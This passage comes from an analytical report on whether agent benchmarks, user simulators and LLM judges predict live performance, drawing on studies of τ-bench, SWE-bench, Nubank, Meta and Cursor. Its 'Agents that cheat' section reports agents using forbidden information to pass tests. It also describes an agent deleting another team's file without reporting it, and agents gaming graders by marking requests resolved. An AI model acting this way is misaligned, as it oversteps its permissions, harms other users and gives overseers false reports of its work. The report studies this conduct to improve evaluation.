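The first half of that conclusion needs some caution, because the hardest tasks were defined as those with no successes in five runs, and some of those runs will have failed through bad luck. Repeating those tasks with the same simulator would probably have produced a few successes too. The same effect can't easily explain the fall from 60% to 39%, but that figure comes from three tasks.

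People also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who had caused the failure.

| Cause of failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

A team that tests only with simulated customers might therefore spend its time correcting the agent's tool calls when it would gain more by improving how the agent handles confused or incomplete requests. But the participants were also playing roles, and a participant may misread the brief, in which case the grader counts the result as a failure. Someone who has really lost a card is unlikely to forget which one, so success with a bank's real customers could be higher than these figures.

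In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a larger comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people on all 165 original τ-bench tasks, with three people attempting each task. The simulators were more cooperative and more alike than the people were. They tended to give all their details at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of objecting. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that raises agents' success rates above what they achieve with people.

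Their overall measure, the User-Sim Index, averages six scores. Four compare how customers behave, one compares how often the agent succeeds, and one compares how customers rate it afterwards. Different groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

On the agent's success rate alone, some simulators came much closer to people. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the success rate differed by an average of 8 points between one group of people and another, and by 10 points between people and GPT-4o. With GPT-5.1, a newer model, the difference was 17 points, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better stand-in for a customer. GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the agent afterwards were also too high, by 18% of the scale.

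Both studies show that simulated customers can give a wrong success rate, usually one that is too high. Because each study kept the agent fixed, neither shows whether simulated customers would rank competing agents in the wrong order.

### Whether the simulator follows its instructions

A simulated customer can also break the test's own rules. The simulators in τ-bench's successor have instructions to disclose information gradually and wait until the agent asks. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measure how often simulators obey such instructions, which is separate from how closely they resemble people. They had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks involving shops, airlines, telecoms and banking, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent.

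The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator, and from 58.8% to 88.6% in the shop tasks alone. A developer could report the lowest or the highest figure for the same agent, so such a score means little unless the report names the simulator.

The most common violation was giving information too early. One simulated telecoms customer began by giving a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request. The agent's success rate was on average only four points lower in runs where this happened, but in successful runs with such a customer, it made about one fewer tool call. If the bank's simulated customer gives her name and date of birth in the first message, the test no longer checks whether the agent would ask for them.

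The simulated customer committed at least one violation in 24.4% of the successful runs. In one, it said it was turning off airplane mode but never did, and the agent still passed. Violations that took the customer away from its goal, such as ending the conversation too soon, were much rarer but lowered the success rate by about 52 points.

A language model wrote the criteria for this study and judged the runs, and one person checked a sample. In telecoms, Jain and Sandhu could test the judge against the log, which records what the simulated customer did to the phone. Of 54 runs in which the customer skipped a required action, 23 still passed every criterion, so the true rate of violations is probably higher than the measured rate.

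### How well graders agree with experts

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues use two results to argue that leaderboards shouldn't depend entirely on LLM judges. In *PHMForge* (2026), a test of agents that predict machine failures, experts agreed with each other at 0.74 to 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An LLM judge agreed with the experts' consensus at only 0.61.

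However, the judge and the experts were rating the quality of 30 test scenarios, not the work of agents. Their agreement was 0.55 on how realistic a scenario was, where the judge was too generous, and 0.58 on whether its difficulty was right. On whether the stored answer was correct, agreement was 0.71, only slightly below the range for experts, and with 30 scenarios that difference could be due to chance. These results suggest that a judge could help the bank look for wrong answers in its own test suite but shouldn't decide how realistic the cases are.

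Gaia2 compares an agent's actions with a plan that people wrote. Its verifier uses fixed rules to check that the agent took the necessary actions, in the required order and at the required times. On 450 hand-labelled runs, the verifier had a precision of 0.99 (99% of the runs it passed were successful) and a recall of 0.95 (it passed 95% of the successful runs). At those rates, an agent with a true success rate of 80% would score about 77%.

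The two graders assessed different things, so these figures don't show that rules are better than judges in general. One checked facts on record, such as whether a card order came before an identity check, and the other assessed how realistic a scenario was, which is a matter of opinion. A bank will need both kinds of grader and should check each one on its own cases.

*DocOps* (2026), a test of agents that edit office documents, shows two ways to check a grader. People reviewed 128 of the grader's decisions by hand and agreed with 122. The six errors were split evenly between undeserved passes and undeserved failures, so they cancelled out in the average score. The researchers then damaged correct documents from 36 tasks in five ways each, for example by deleting a required file or altering content that should have stayed the same. The grader caught 174 of the 180 faults. It missed a few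 of the subtler ones, including one the researchers considered harmless.

The bank could run the second check without hiring anyone. It would take correct final databases, change an address in one, remove a card order from another, and test whether the grader detects the errors.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

A grader can work as intended and still accept work that a user would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

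On average, the models' patches passed the tests for about 56% of the reported faults, but the maintainers would have accepted patches for only about 21%. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already adopted. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which reduces the average gap from 35 percentage points to 24.

METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in that correction. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could be from about 55% to 81%. The corrected gap would then be between 18 and 30 points, which is still substantial at either end.

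Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards. More seriously, some broke other parts of the software or didn't solve the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. Maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests. These covered 27 faults, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one of them.

The study also offers a small example of an automated score exaggerating one improvement between models and largely missing another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 faults and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the maintainers' acceptance rate hardly rose, because many of the additional patches were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63, only three more than Opus 4, yet its code was noticeably better.

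METR also found that acceptance rose about ten points a year more slowly than test scores. This result is weak because it isn't significant at the usual 5% level, and the difference shrank to four points, with a standard error of 12, when METR looked only at models that were the best of their time.

The agents worked under harder conditions than human developers ordinarily do, because each agent had a single attempt, while a developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR says better instructions might fix many of the rejected patches, and it doesn't claim that the models were unable to satisfy a maintainer. The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognised some of the old human patches. All the models are now more than a year old, so the gap may be quite different for current ones.

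The reason for the gap does apply elsewhere. Even for a firm that maintains similar software, code has to meet a lower standard to pass the tests than to be worth adding to the project.

### Agents that cheat

An agent may also pass a test in a way the test's designers didn't mean to allow. Hamin and Edelman describe agents that solved SWE-bench Verified tasks using information about the fix that they shouldn't have had. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts it as cheating when a model leaves the permitted scope of a task or takes a prohibited action. Its staff didn't prompt the models to cheat. They used a language model to search the records for violations, and they treat the rates they found as minimums because the search may miss some.

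In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, showing how often each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how often it cheats.

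The scenarios cover more than tampering with a score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A grader that measured only the free space would have recorded a success.

Cheating makes a score ambiguous. Suppose two agents each pass 80 of a bank's 100 test cases, but the first passes one of them by cheating and the second passes 30 that way. The first agent has done 79 cases properly and the second only 50. If the shortcuts don't work with real customers, the second agent's success rate on similar live requests could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, depending on how many of the 30 cases it could have handled without cheating.

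When cheating rates differ as much as 0.8% and 62.8%, an agent can outscore a better one by cheating. The bank can't use these rates to decide how much to subtract from an agent's score, because they come from Gray Swan's scenarios, and an agent may find more or fewer shortcuts in the bank's test. To work that out, the bank has to read a sample of its own successful runs.

Some shortcuts also work outside the test. If the bank's agent can mark a request as resolved, and the grader checks only that mark, the agent may learn nothing from failing to order the card, and the bank won't find out about the failure until the customer writes again.

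### The faults that a private test shares

A bank that writes its own test can still have wrong answers in it. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) audited BIRD, a well-known set of database questions. BIRD's makers had used double-blind annotation followed by an expert review, more care than most firms could manage, yet the audit found errors throughout the part it checked. An AI agent built for the audit found more errors than human experts had found in the earlier work.

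Errors may go unnoticed for longer in a private suite. Outsiders found the faults in τ-bench because they could read the tasks and compare the answers with the policies. Nobody outside the bank will do that for its suite, and the employees who run it may be too used to the bank's rules to notice that an answer breaks one.

A tailored test is just as likely as a public benchmark to credit an agent that does nothing, since any realistic set of requests includes some that the agent should refuse. If a bank writes its own cases but has a general-purpose model play the customers, those customers will also be as cooperative as the ones in a public benchmark. But the bank has the advantage of being able to compare the simulated conversations with transcripts of real ones and adjust the simulator's instructions. Seshadri and colleagues found that, for some groups, telling simulators to be less polite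 could bring results closer to those with real people.

LLM judges need the same checks in both settings, and so do the permissions an agent has during a test. Keeping the test cases private stops an agent from finding the answers online, but it could still read an answer file left in the test environment or alter the record that the grader will inspect.

The fault METR found is the easiest one for a tailored test to avoid. The bank can ask the employees who would otherwise do the work whether they would accept the result, and build the grader around their reasons. It should also show them some of their colleagues' work without telling them whose it is, because the maintainers' 68% shows that experienced people reject much of each other's work too.

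Several of these checks take little effort, so the bank can run them before it tests any agent. An agent that does nothing should fail every case, the stored answer should pass, and a deliberately damaged result should fail. Employees can then play the customers in a sample of cases, and the bank can compare the agent's success rate with its rate on simulated customers. Employees are an imperfect substitute for real customers, since they know the bank's rules and will probably explain a lost card more clearly than most customers would.

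## Live experiments in deployed products

Employees who play customers can expose faults in a test, but they can't show whether agents that score higher are more useful to the public. That requires test scores and A/B results for the same versions of a product, the kind of record Schultzberg needs to check trial-level surrogacy. Few companies have published anything similar, and in each case people who work on the product did the measuring.

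### Nubank's judges

Nubank's card-delivery agent does almost the same job as the missing-card agent. It can read a customer's profile, check where a card is and order a replacement. Gupta and colleagues built five LLM judges to score its conversations. Three operations analysts labelled between 90 and 888 conversations for each judge, wrote down their reasons and settled disagreements by majority vote.

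GEPA, an automatic method, then rewrote each judge's prompt. It has a stronger model read the judge's mistakes and the analysts' reasons and propose new wording, then keeps the versions that score better. Gupta and colleagues measured accuracy on the 30% of conversations they had kept out of the tuning. The table covers four of the five judges and omits the one that checks whether the agent resolved the whole request.

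| What the judge checks | Labelled conversations | Always giving the commoner label | First prompt | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to order a replacement | 888 | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Collecting the delivery address | 90 | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Checking the delivery data | 816 | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51% | 74% | 77% |

The first prompt for the address judge had about 12 lines. With this prompt, the judge marked the agent down for not asking for an address even when the customer only wanted to track a card or had confirmed the address on file. The tuned prompt has about 80 lines. It tells the judge to check whether the customer needs a new card, whether the bank will post one and whether it will go to the same address, before checking whether the agent collected all the details.

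This judge's improvement is less certain than it looks because its held-out set had only about 27 conversations. The tuned judge was right on 24 of them, while always giving the more common label would have been right on 21. The published margin of error is zero, but it covers only differences between repeated runs. The margin of error from the small sample is about 12 points.

Tuning also increased agreement between different judge models. Gupta and colleagues measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the replacement check, kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini rose from 0 to 0.75, and kappa between GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.95. The starting value was 0 because GPT-4.1-mini had given every conversation the same label. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where it scored 78% with the first prompt on a set split almost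 evenly between the two labels.

Models can also agree on a wrong verdict, so accuracy against the analysts' labels matters more than kappa. The tuned judge of delivery data is still wrong in more than a quarter of cases. If it is right 73% of the time on both good and bad conversations, a real 20-point fall in the failure rate will look like a fall of about 9 points.

### Ten versions with real customers

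The first version of the agent, V0, could search Nubank's help material and transfer customers to staff, but it couldn't look up or order a card. Later versions added a step-by-step routine, tools for tracking cards, early transfer of frustrated customers, the ability to order a replacement, and limits on reply length. The team made each change in response to failures the judges had found. It released each version first to 1% of traffic and then to a larger share.

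Versions whose test failure rates fell more also had larger gains with customers. V8 and V10 cut the average failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points and had the largest gains in satisfaction, up to 37 points above V0. V6 barely improved test results or satisfaction. The share of customers who got what they needed without help from staff rose by 29 points.

Nubank measures satisfaction by asking customers how likely they are to recommend the service. Scores of this type are normally the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics, so a gain of 37 points doesn't mean that 37% more customers were satisfied.

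In one change, the team replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, and the agent at first stopped calling tools to look up a customer's details before replying. The prompt had never explicitly required these lookups, and GPT-5 follows instructions more literally than GPT-4.1. The team restored them by adding an instruction to call the tools before writing any reply that depends on the customer's own data. The GPT-5 version then failed less often than the GPT-4.1 version on every judge except the one for conciseness, and it also did better with customers.

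A general benchmark would probably have favoured GPT-5, which proved better in the end, but it wouldn't have shown that the team's prompt relied on a habit of the old model. Most of the other changes were to the routine or the tools. A general benchmark can't predict the effects of those changes because they don't alter the model's public score.

Nubank's own test may still predict customer satisfaction less well than the results suggest. V0 couldn't act on a customer's request, and later versions could do more and more, so almost any sensible measure would have risen along with satisfaction, including a count of the agent's tools. V6 is the best evidence against this explanation, because it came late in the series and improved neither the test score nor satisfaction, but it is only one version. With ten versions, an observed correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with a true correlation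 anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95.

The team also used the judges' scores to exclude versions that looked unpromising. Customers never rated those versions, so the team can't tell how often the test rejects a good one. A bank could find out by releasing a few rejected versions to 1% of its customers, provided the versions have only harmless faults, such as wordiness.

Nubank used the same method for four other agents. For two of them, published test results can be compared with live results.

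| Agent | Fall in test failures (points) | Gain in satisfaction (points) | Gain in self-service (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | 20 to 25 for the best versions | 37 | 29 |
| Debt management | 3.5 | 40 | 2.9 |
| Credit limits | 11 and 15 on two of its judges | 4.5 | 7.5 |

The debt agent improved least on its test and most with customers, while the credit-limit agent improved substantially on its test but only slightly with customers. The agents had different judges and different starting points, so their test results aren't on a common scale. A bank therefore can't use Nubank's ratio of test gains to live gains for its own agent, and has to measure the ratio for each product.

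Gupta and colleagues also report that satisfaction with the card-delivery agent came within 10 points of satisfaction with expert staff. This comparison probably favors the agent, because staff receive the cases it can't handle.

### Meta's audit of 489 comparisons

The largest published record comes from Meta. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, tried to predict A/B results for a conversational assistant that uses tools. Each experiment takes seven days, and the teams have more candidate versions than they can test. The method has four steps:

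1. The candidate version answers 4,832 fixed prompts from logged conversations.
2. A classifier estimates from each answer how likely the user is to start a new session within six hours.
3. The raw score is the candidate's average minus the average for the current version, called the control.
4. A formula fitted to past experiments combines the raw score with three other facts known before launch. One is whether the candidate's model belongs to a higher, lower or equal capability tier. The other two appear to measure the formatting and length of the answers.

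The method predicts whether a candidate will raise or lower engagement only when the interval around its forecast excludes zero. A prediction is correct if the A/B test then shows a clear effect in the same direction.

The full record has 489 contrasts, each comparing one candidate with its control, from 27 experiments. The strongest evidence is the 113 contrasts from eight experiments that ran after Li and colleagues had frozen the formula and tried it on one earlier batch. The method made 75 calls on these, the experiments found 68 clear effects, and 58 calls were correct. F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed effects, is

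2 × 58 / (75 + 68) = 81.1%.

The other 17 calls were for contrasts where the experiment found no clear effect, so none was in the wrong direction. Using the raw score alone gave an F1 of 34.3% and 31 calls in the wrong direction.

| | Contrasts | F1, raw score | F1, full method | Wrong direction, raw score | Wrong direction, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from different tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% | 31 | 0 |
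| Models from the same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% | 31 | 0 |

These 113 contrasts contain less information than 113 separate experiments would, because candidates in the same experiment can share a control and one experiment supplied 36 of the contrasts. If every experiment counts equally, the method's average F1 falls to 63.0%, compared with 16.0% for the raw score. These averages are unstable because three of the eight experiments had only one contrast each. The forecasts were made before the experiments, but Li and colleagues chose the analysis, including the split by tier, after the results were in.

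### Three links between a test and an experiment

Li and colleagues describe the forecast as a chain of three alignments.

First, the classifier's label differs from the experiments' outcome. The classifier learned to predict whether a user returns within six hours, while the experiments measure engagement over seven days. If quick returns had little to do with lasting engagement, even accurate predictions of them would be a poor guide to the outcome.

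The second alignment is between the classifier and the behaviour of new versions. The classifier learned from answers that earlier versions gave to real users. A new model may write in a style that was rare in those answers, so high accuracy on old conversations doesn't guarantee accurate scores on new ones.

Finally, the set of prompts has to match the live experiment. The mix of cases, the length of the conversations and the method for converting test results into a live effect all have to preserve the real differences between versions. A bank that tests only first messages could miss an agent that loses track of the card halfway through a conversation.

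The order matters for finding faults, because better prompts can't fix a classifier that learned the wrong label. But Li and colleagues tested only the whole chain and did not validate the first two links separately.

The 31 wrong calls look like a failure of the second link, since they all involve models from different tiers. In these cases, the formula overrode the classifier more than it corrected it. The earlier batch, also from after the freeze, had 22 contrasts between tiers. The raw score got the direction wrong in all 22, and the tier information alone was enough to reverse them.

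This matters for the choice between general and tailored tests because a capability tier ranks models roughly, much as a general benchmark does. Li and colleagues didn't try a public benchmark, but one that sorted the models into the same tiers could have supplied the same information. The formula would still have needed data from past experiments to relate tiers to engagement in this product.

Tier information can't fully replace the tailored test. When Li and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of a tier-only rule from earlier experiments, the intervals were so wide that the rule yielded no decisions in the earlier batch. On an older set of 84 contrasts, tier alone had an F1 of 48%, the classifier alone 64%, and the full method 87%.

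A general ranking cannot help a bank compare two prompts for the same model, as it would within a tier. For these within-tier comparisons, the full method made 42 calls, of which 25 were correct and none was in the wrong direction. It beat the raw score by only 3.7 points, with a range from 0 to 11 when Li and colleagues resampled whole experiments. The tailored test therefore predicted moderately well here, but there is little evidence that the more elaborate formula helped.

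### Other evaluators and longer conversations

Meta's teams already used five other offline evaluators, a mix of LLM judges and rule-based checks. On 157 contrasts from seven experiments, the best of them had an F1 of 46.7%, two more scored about 45%, and the other two scored 16.7% and 0%. The new method reached 72.4%. Random guesses about direction scored 41%, though on a different set of contrasts.

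The gap partly reflects a difference in purpose. The new method had learned from earlier A/B tests and used information about the models' tiers, while Li and colleagues used the other evaluators' scores without adjusting them. The classifier's raw score beat the best of the five by only 8.3 points, which could be due to chance. Scores for two of the five are also approximations taken from screenshots. Still, the comparison shows that a company can rely on several evaluators, none of which forecasts its live outcome well.

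Li and colleagues also compared ways of building the test. They had a language model pick the moments in old conversations where a good and a bad assistant would be most likely to differ. With 100 such cases, F1 was 66%, against 32% for 100 random cases from the same pool. Continuing 250 of the selected conversations for three turns with a simulated user gave an F1 of 80%, slightly better than scoring single answers to all 5,000 cases. They found these settings by trying many on the same data, and in a broader comparison the gain from longer conversations was too uncertain to confirm. A bank could still try this cheaply by testing fewer cases and continuing each for more turns.

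The greatest limitation for a bank is that the measured outcome is engagement. Li and colleagues say that engagement is not user welfare, since a person may return because an answer helped or because it didn't. Engagement also isn't task success. A customer who contacts the bank again six hours after asking about a lost card probably still has a problem, so the event that Meta's classifier rewards would often count as a failure for a support agent.

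*A/B Agent* (2026), also from industry, reports a similar result for a different task, with a correlation of 0.67 between a language model's ratings of proposed product strategies and A/B test results. The model rated plans for experiments, though, not agents that serve customers.

### Cursor's claim about CursorBench

Jain claims that CursorBench, Cursor's private coding test, follows live results more closely than public benchmarks do. This is the most direct claim in favour of a tailored test. The evidence is one chart that compares scores with Cursor's live measurements. Jain describes the measurements as high-level signs of interaction and output quality, but doesn't define them or explain how Cursor combines them.

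*When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), an independent critique, praises the method as engineering practice but objects that outsiders can't verify any of the claims. The chart is also out of date because it used version 3 of CursorBench, and good agreement on that version doesn't necessarily carry over to the harder tasks of version 4.1.

Cursor's own figures also suggest that CursorBench and public benchmarks rank models in mostly the same order. *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives scores for ten models on CursorBench and two public benchmarks. The rank correlation with CursorBench, calculated from those scores, is 0.88 for Terminal-Bench and 0.87 for SWE-bench Multilingual. If CursorBench had a rank correlation of 0.9 with developers' outcomes for these ten models, Terminal-Bench's correlation with those outcomes would have to be at least 0.58.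 CursorBench could still predict the outcomes considerably better, but Terminal-Bench would also have some predictive value.

The disagreements between benchmarks matter more when a buyer is choosing between leading models, and some of them favour Cursor. Its Composer 2 model ranks second of the ten on CursorBench, third on Terminal-Bench and fifth on SWE-bench Multilingual. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports a similar pattern for the later Composer 2.5, which came third on several independent coding benchmarks but ranked higher on CursorBench. Live data could show whether these models serve Cursor's users better or only fit its test, but Cursor controls those data too, so they are not independent.

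In *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic calls Cursor an unusually neutral judge because its product supports models from every major developer. But Cursor also sells its own models, and Anthropic was using Cursor's assessment to promote an Anthropic model. According to the article, Cursor's engineers built the test after noticing that public scores no longer matched developers' reactions. This is a plausible reason to build a tailored test, but it doesn't show how well the test works.

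Cursor supplements CursorBench with A/B tests of different scaffolds on real usage, and tracks a "Keep Rate" based on how much of the agent's code users keep. In one experiment, it removed the agent's semantic search tool, which finds code by meaning, and found that the tool mattered most for questions about large collections of code. Live tests also catch changes that score well with a grader but make the product worse to use.

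### Seven public benchmarks against users' ratings

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), Chen, Malhotra and colleagues tested general benchmarks more directly by running A/B tests with about 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. After each piece of work, the interface prompted the user for a rating from one to five stars. One experiment compared Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5 in the same scaffold, and ratings were 7.8% lower overall for GPT-5.

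Chen and colleagues then matched types of work to seven public benchmarks. Positive numbers in the table favour GPT-5.

| Type of work | Difference in users' ratings | Difference on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Repairing automated build checks | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing reported issues | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
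| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing programs from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven types of work. A team choosing by benchmark scores would have picked the model its users liked less. Benchmarks and user preferences agreed more closely in an earlier experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four benchmarks and tied on one, and users preferred it for all seven types of work.

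Chen and colleagues describe the GPT-5 result as a negative correlation across types of work, but they give the coefficient as −0.18 in their table and −0.11 in their text. Recalculating it from their published differences gives about +0.3. None of these values can be distinguished from zero, because there are only seven types of work and some comparisons use as few as 35 ratings. The overall preference for Claude Sonnet 4 is much stronger evidence than the correlation.

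One likely reason for the mismatch is that the benchmarks give an agent a complete task and no further input, while users talk to it as it works. Sessions with GPT-5 had 32% fewer user messages and 16% fewer code uploads, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that users gave up. In another experiment, showing users the agent's plan raised ratings by 3.1%, an effect that a benchmark without users can't measure.

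Accuracy scores also leave out speed, which users notice. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) cites Copilot Arena, which collects developers' choices between code suggestions while they work. Copilot Arena's rankings differed from offline rankings, and delay affected whether developers accepted a suggestion.

The OpenHands experiments show that general benchmarks can fail to predict which of two strong models users will prefer. Chen and colleagues didn't build a tailored test, so the experiments don't show whether one would have predicted this correctly. Nubank and Meta compared tailored tests with live results but left out public benchmarks. Only Cursor claims to have compared both kinds of test with the same live outcomes, and it has published the least detail.

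### Measuring reliability after release

None of these tests predicts perfectly, so companies release new versions in stages. Nubank starts with 1% to 5% of traffic and monitors satisfaction, self-service, transfers to staff and errors. Suppose a bank with 10,000 missing-card requests a month releases a version that sends 2% of cards to the wrong address. A full release would affect about 200 customers in a month, while a 1% release would affect about two.

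Such a small release reveals only large problems. In its first 100 requests, there is a 13% chance that no card goes to the wrong address. The margin of error on a success rate of 80% is about 8 points with 100 requests and 3.5 points with 500, which a 5% release would take a month to collect. A staged release limits the damage from a bad version, but the bank needs a larger A/B test to tell whether a new version is slightly better than the old one.

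The escalation rate, the share of conversations that the agent passes to staff, is available almost immediately. Nubank's agent passes on a conversation when the request falls outside its routines, when it can't get the data it needs, or when it has low confidence in its reply. The rate can therefore rise because a tool broke or because customers are asking about a new product. A lower rate isn't always an improvement, because the rate also falls if the agent stops escalating when its confidence is low.

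The repeat-contact rate catches some of those hidden failures. If an agent wrongly promises a customer a card, the customer will often write again when it doesn't arrive. However, the measure takes days to collect and misses customers who give up. For Nubank's debt agent, repeat contacts improved along with self-service.

Error rates cover faults outside the conversation. Self-service fell by 1.5 points for Nubank's product-explanation agent, and Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop to temporary failures in requests to the language model. A test that scores only finished conversations wouldn't have predicted it.

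*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the same automatic checks before release and in production. If the bank's agent confirms the customer's identity in 99% of test cases but only 94% of live ones, the team knows to investigate that step. The cause may be a new type of request, a fault in a tool or a test that was too easy.

Automatic checks share their blind spots in both settings, so a bank also needs people to audit a random sample of conversations, including those without complaints. It can combine the audit with a judge's scores for all the other conversations. Suppose auditors find that 80% of 200 sampled conversations succeeded, while the judge passes 85% of the same 200 and 83% of the rest. The judge is 5 points too generous on the sample, so a simple corrected estimate is

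80% + (83% − 85%) = 78%.

Chen and colleagues use a refined version of this method because users rated only about 5% of sessions. They trained a model to predict the missing ratings and report that it narrowed their confidence intervals by about 40%. But the model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings, which by the standard formula should narrow an interval by about 4%. The intervals may be too narrow if the researchers used the same rated sessions both to train the model and to correct its predictions.

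The method also depends on the rated sessions being typical. Users who left ratings sent more messages than those who didn't, though the two groups were otherwise similar. A bank can avoid this problem by choosing its audit sample at random instead of relying on customers who volunteer a rating.

A bank has to read satisfaction and self-service rates together because raising one can lower the other. Suppose 800 of 1,000 customers have easy requests and 200 have hard ones, and the agent satisfies 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. If it handles everyone, 80% of its customers are satisfied. If it passes all the hard requests to staff, satisfaction with the agent rises to 90% even though the agent has not improved, and the share of requests it handles alone falls from 100% to 80%.

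Nubank's early transfer of frustrated customers could have raised the agent's satisfaction score in this way. It can't explain the whole improvement, because self-service rose by 29 points over the same series of versions. To tell whether customers are better off, a bank should also measure satisfaction among everyone who asked for help, whether the agent or staff finished the job. If staff satisfy 70% of the hard cases in the example, transferring those cases to them raises overall satisfaction from 80% to 86%, but gives staff 200 more conversations to handle.

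## What practitioners report and what incidents show

Most companies that run agents publish neither test scores nor A/B results, so outsiders learn about these agents mainly from interviews, surveys and accounts of failures. This evidence helps explain how teams work and how agents go wrong, but it is weak evidence of how well any test predicts performance in deployment.

### How teams with live agents evaluate them

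Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues give the most detailed account in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use, starting with large technology companies in their own professional network. They also surveyed 306 practitioners across 26 domains, including finance, technology and healthcare, using a 47-question survey circulated at events, through an online course and on social media.

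The main survey results cover only the 86 responses that explicitly described a system in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so many of the other respondents may not have said how far along their system was. Some of the best-known percentages come from the 20 interviews, not the survey. The margins of error in the table come from standard calculations that assume random samples, but these samples were not random.

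| Finding | Share | Number of answers | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 | 12 |
| People check the agent's outputs | 74% | 31 | 15 |
| The team prompts existing models without training them further | 70% | 20 | 20 |
| The team has no benchmark set | 75% | 20 | 19 |
| Technical performance is the hardest challenge | 38% | 29 | 18 |

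Two of these results are weaker than the study's summary suggests. The summary describes 74% of teams as depending primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so 74% is the share that use human review at all. About half also use LLM judges, and 42% use fixed rules. The study also calls reliability the top challenge, but this is based on 11 of 29 people ranking "core technical performance" first, a category that includes speed, scalability and computing resources.

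Public benchmarks rarely came up in the interviews. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of tasks with expected outputs and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. The other five had built their own sets, one from scratch with expert labels and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Teams also chose models by trying the strongest available ones on their own work.

Their reasons were mostly practical. Regulated industries have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. A company that sells voice agents gives each client different tools and local dialogue, so one standard test wouldn't fit them all. Feedback can also be slow. If an agent prepares insurance approvals, its errors may go unnoticed until a patient's approval is late or someone loses money. Coding teams have an easier time because they can compile the code and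 run its tests.

All the interviewed teams that used LLM judges combined them with human review. The judge rated its confidence in each response, and experts reviewed the ones with low confidence. On some teams, experts also reviewed a random sample of the rest.

This doesn't show that public benchmarks predict badly. Most of the teams had no tailored test set either, so their choices may be better evidence of the cost of building one than of which kind of test predicts better. The interviews support testing each change on the actual system. One team kept old models running because newer ones broke its workflows. Similarly, GPT-5 at first stopped looking up customers' details at Nubank.

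### How a deployment can be more reliable than its agent

Teams deploy imperfect agents by limiting the harm a mistake can do. One agent that investigates software incidents can write a report for engineers but can't change the live system. Other agents work in a sandbox, an isolated copy where software checks their changes before release. About half of the surveyed systems serve the company's own employees, who can spot errors and whose problems are less serious than a customer's. In 16 of the 20 teams interviewed, people set the sequence of tasks in advance.

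Short runs help because errors have less time to accumulate. Suppose a bank's agent investigates disputed payments in 40 steps, each with an independent 97% chance of success. Without checks, it completes 0.97⁴⁰, or 30%, of cases correctly. Now suppose an employee reviews the work after every ten steps and finds and repairs 90% of the faulty stretches. A ten-step stretch succeeds 74% of the time on its own, so the chance that it is correct after review is

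0.74 + 0.26 × 0.90 = 0.97.

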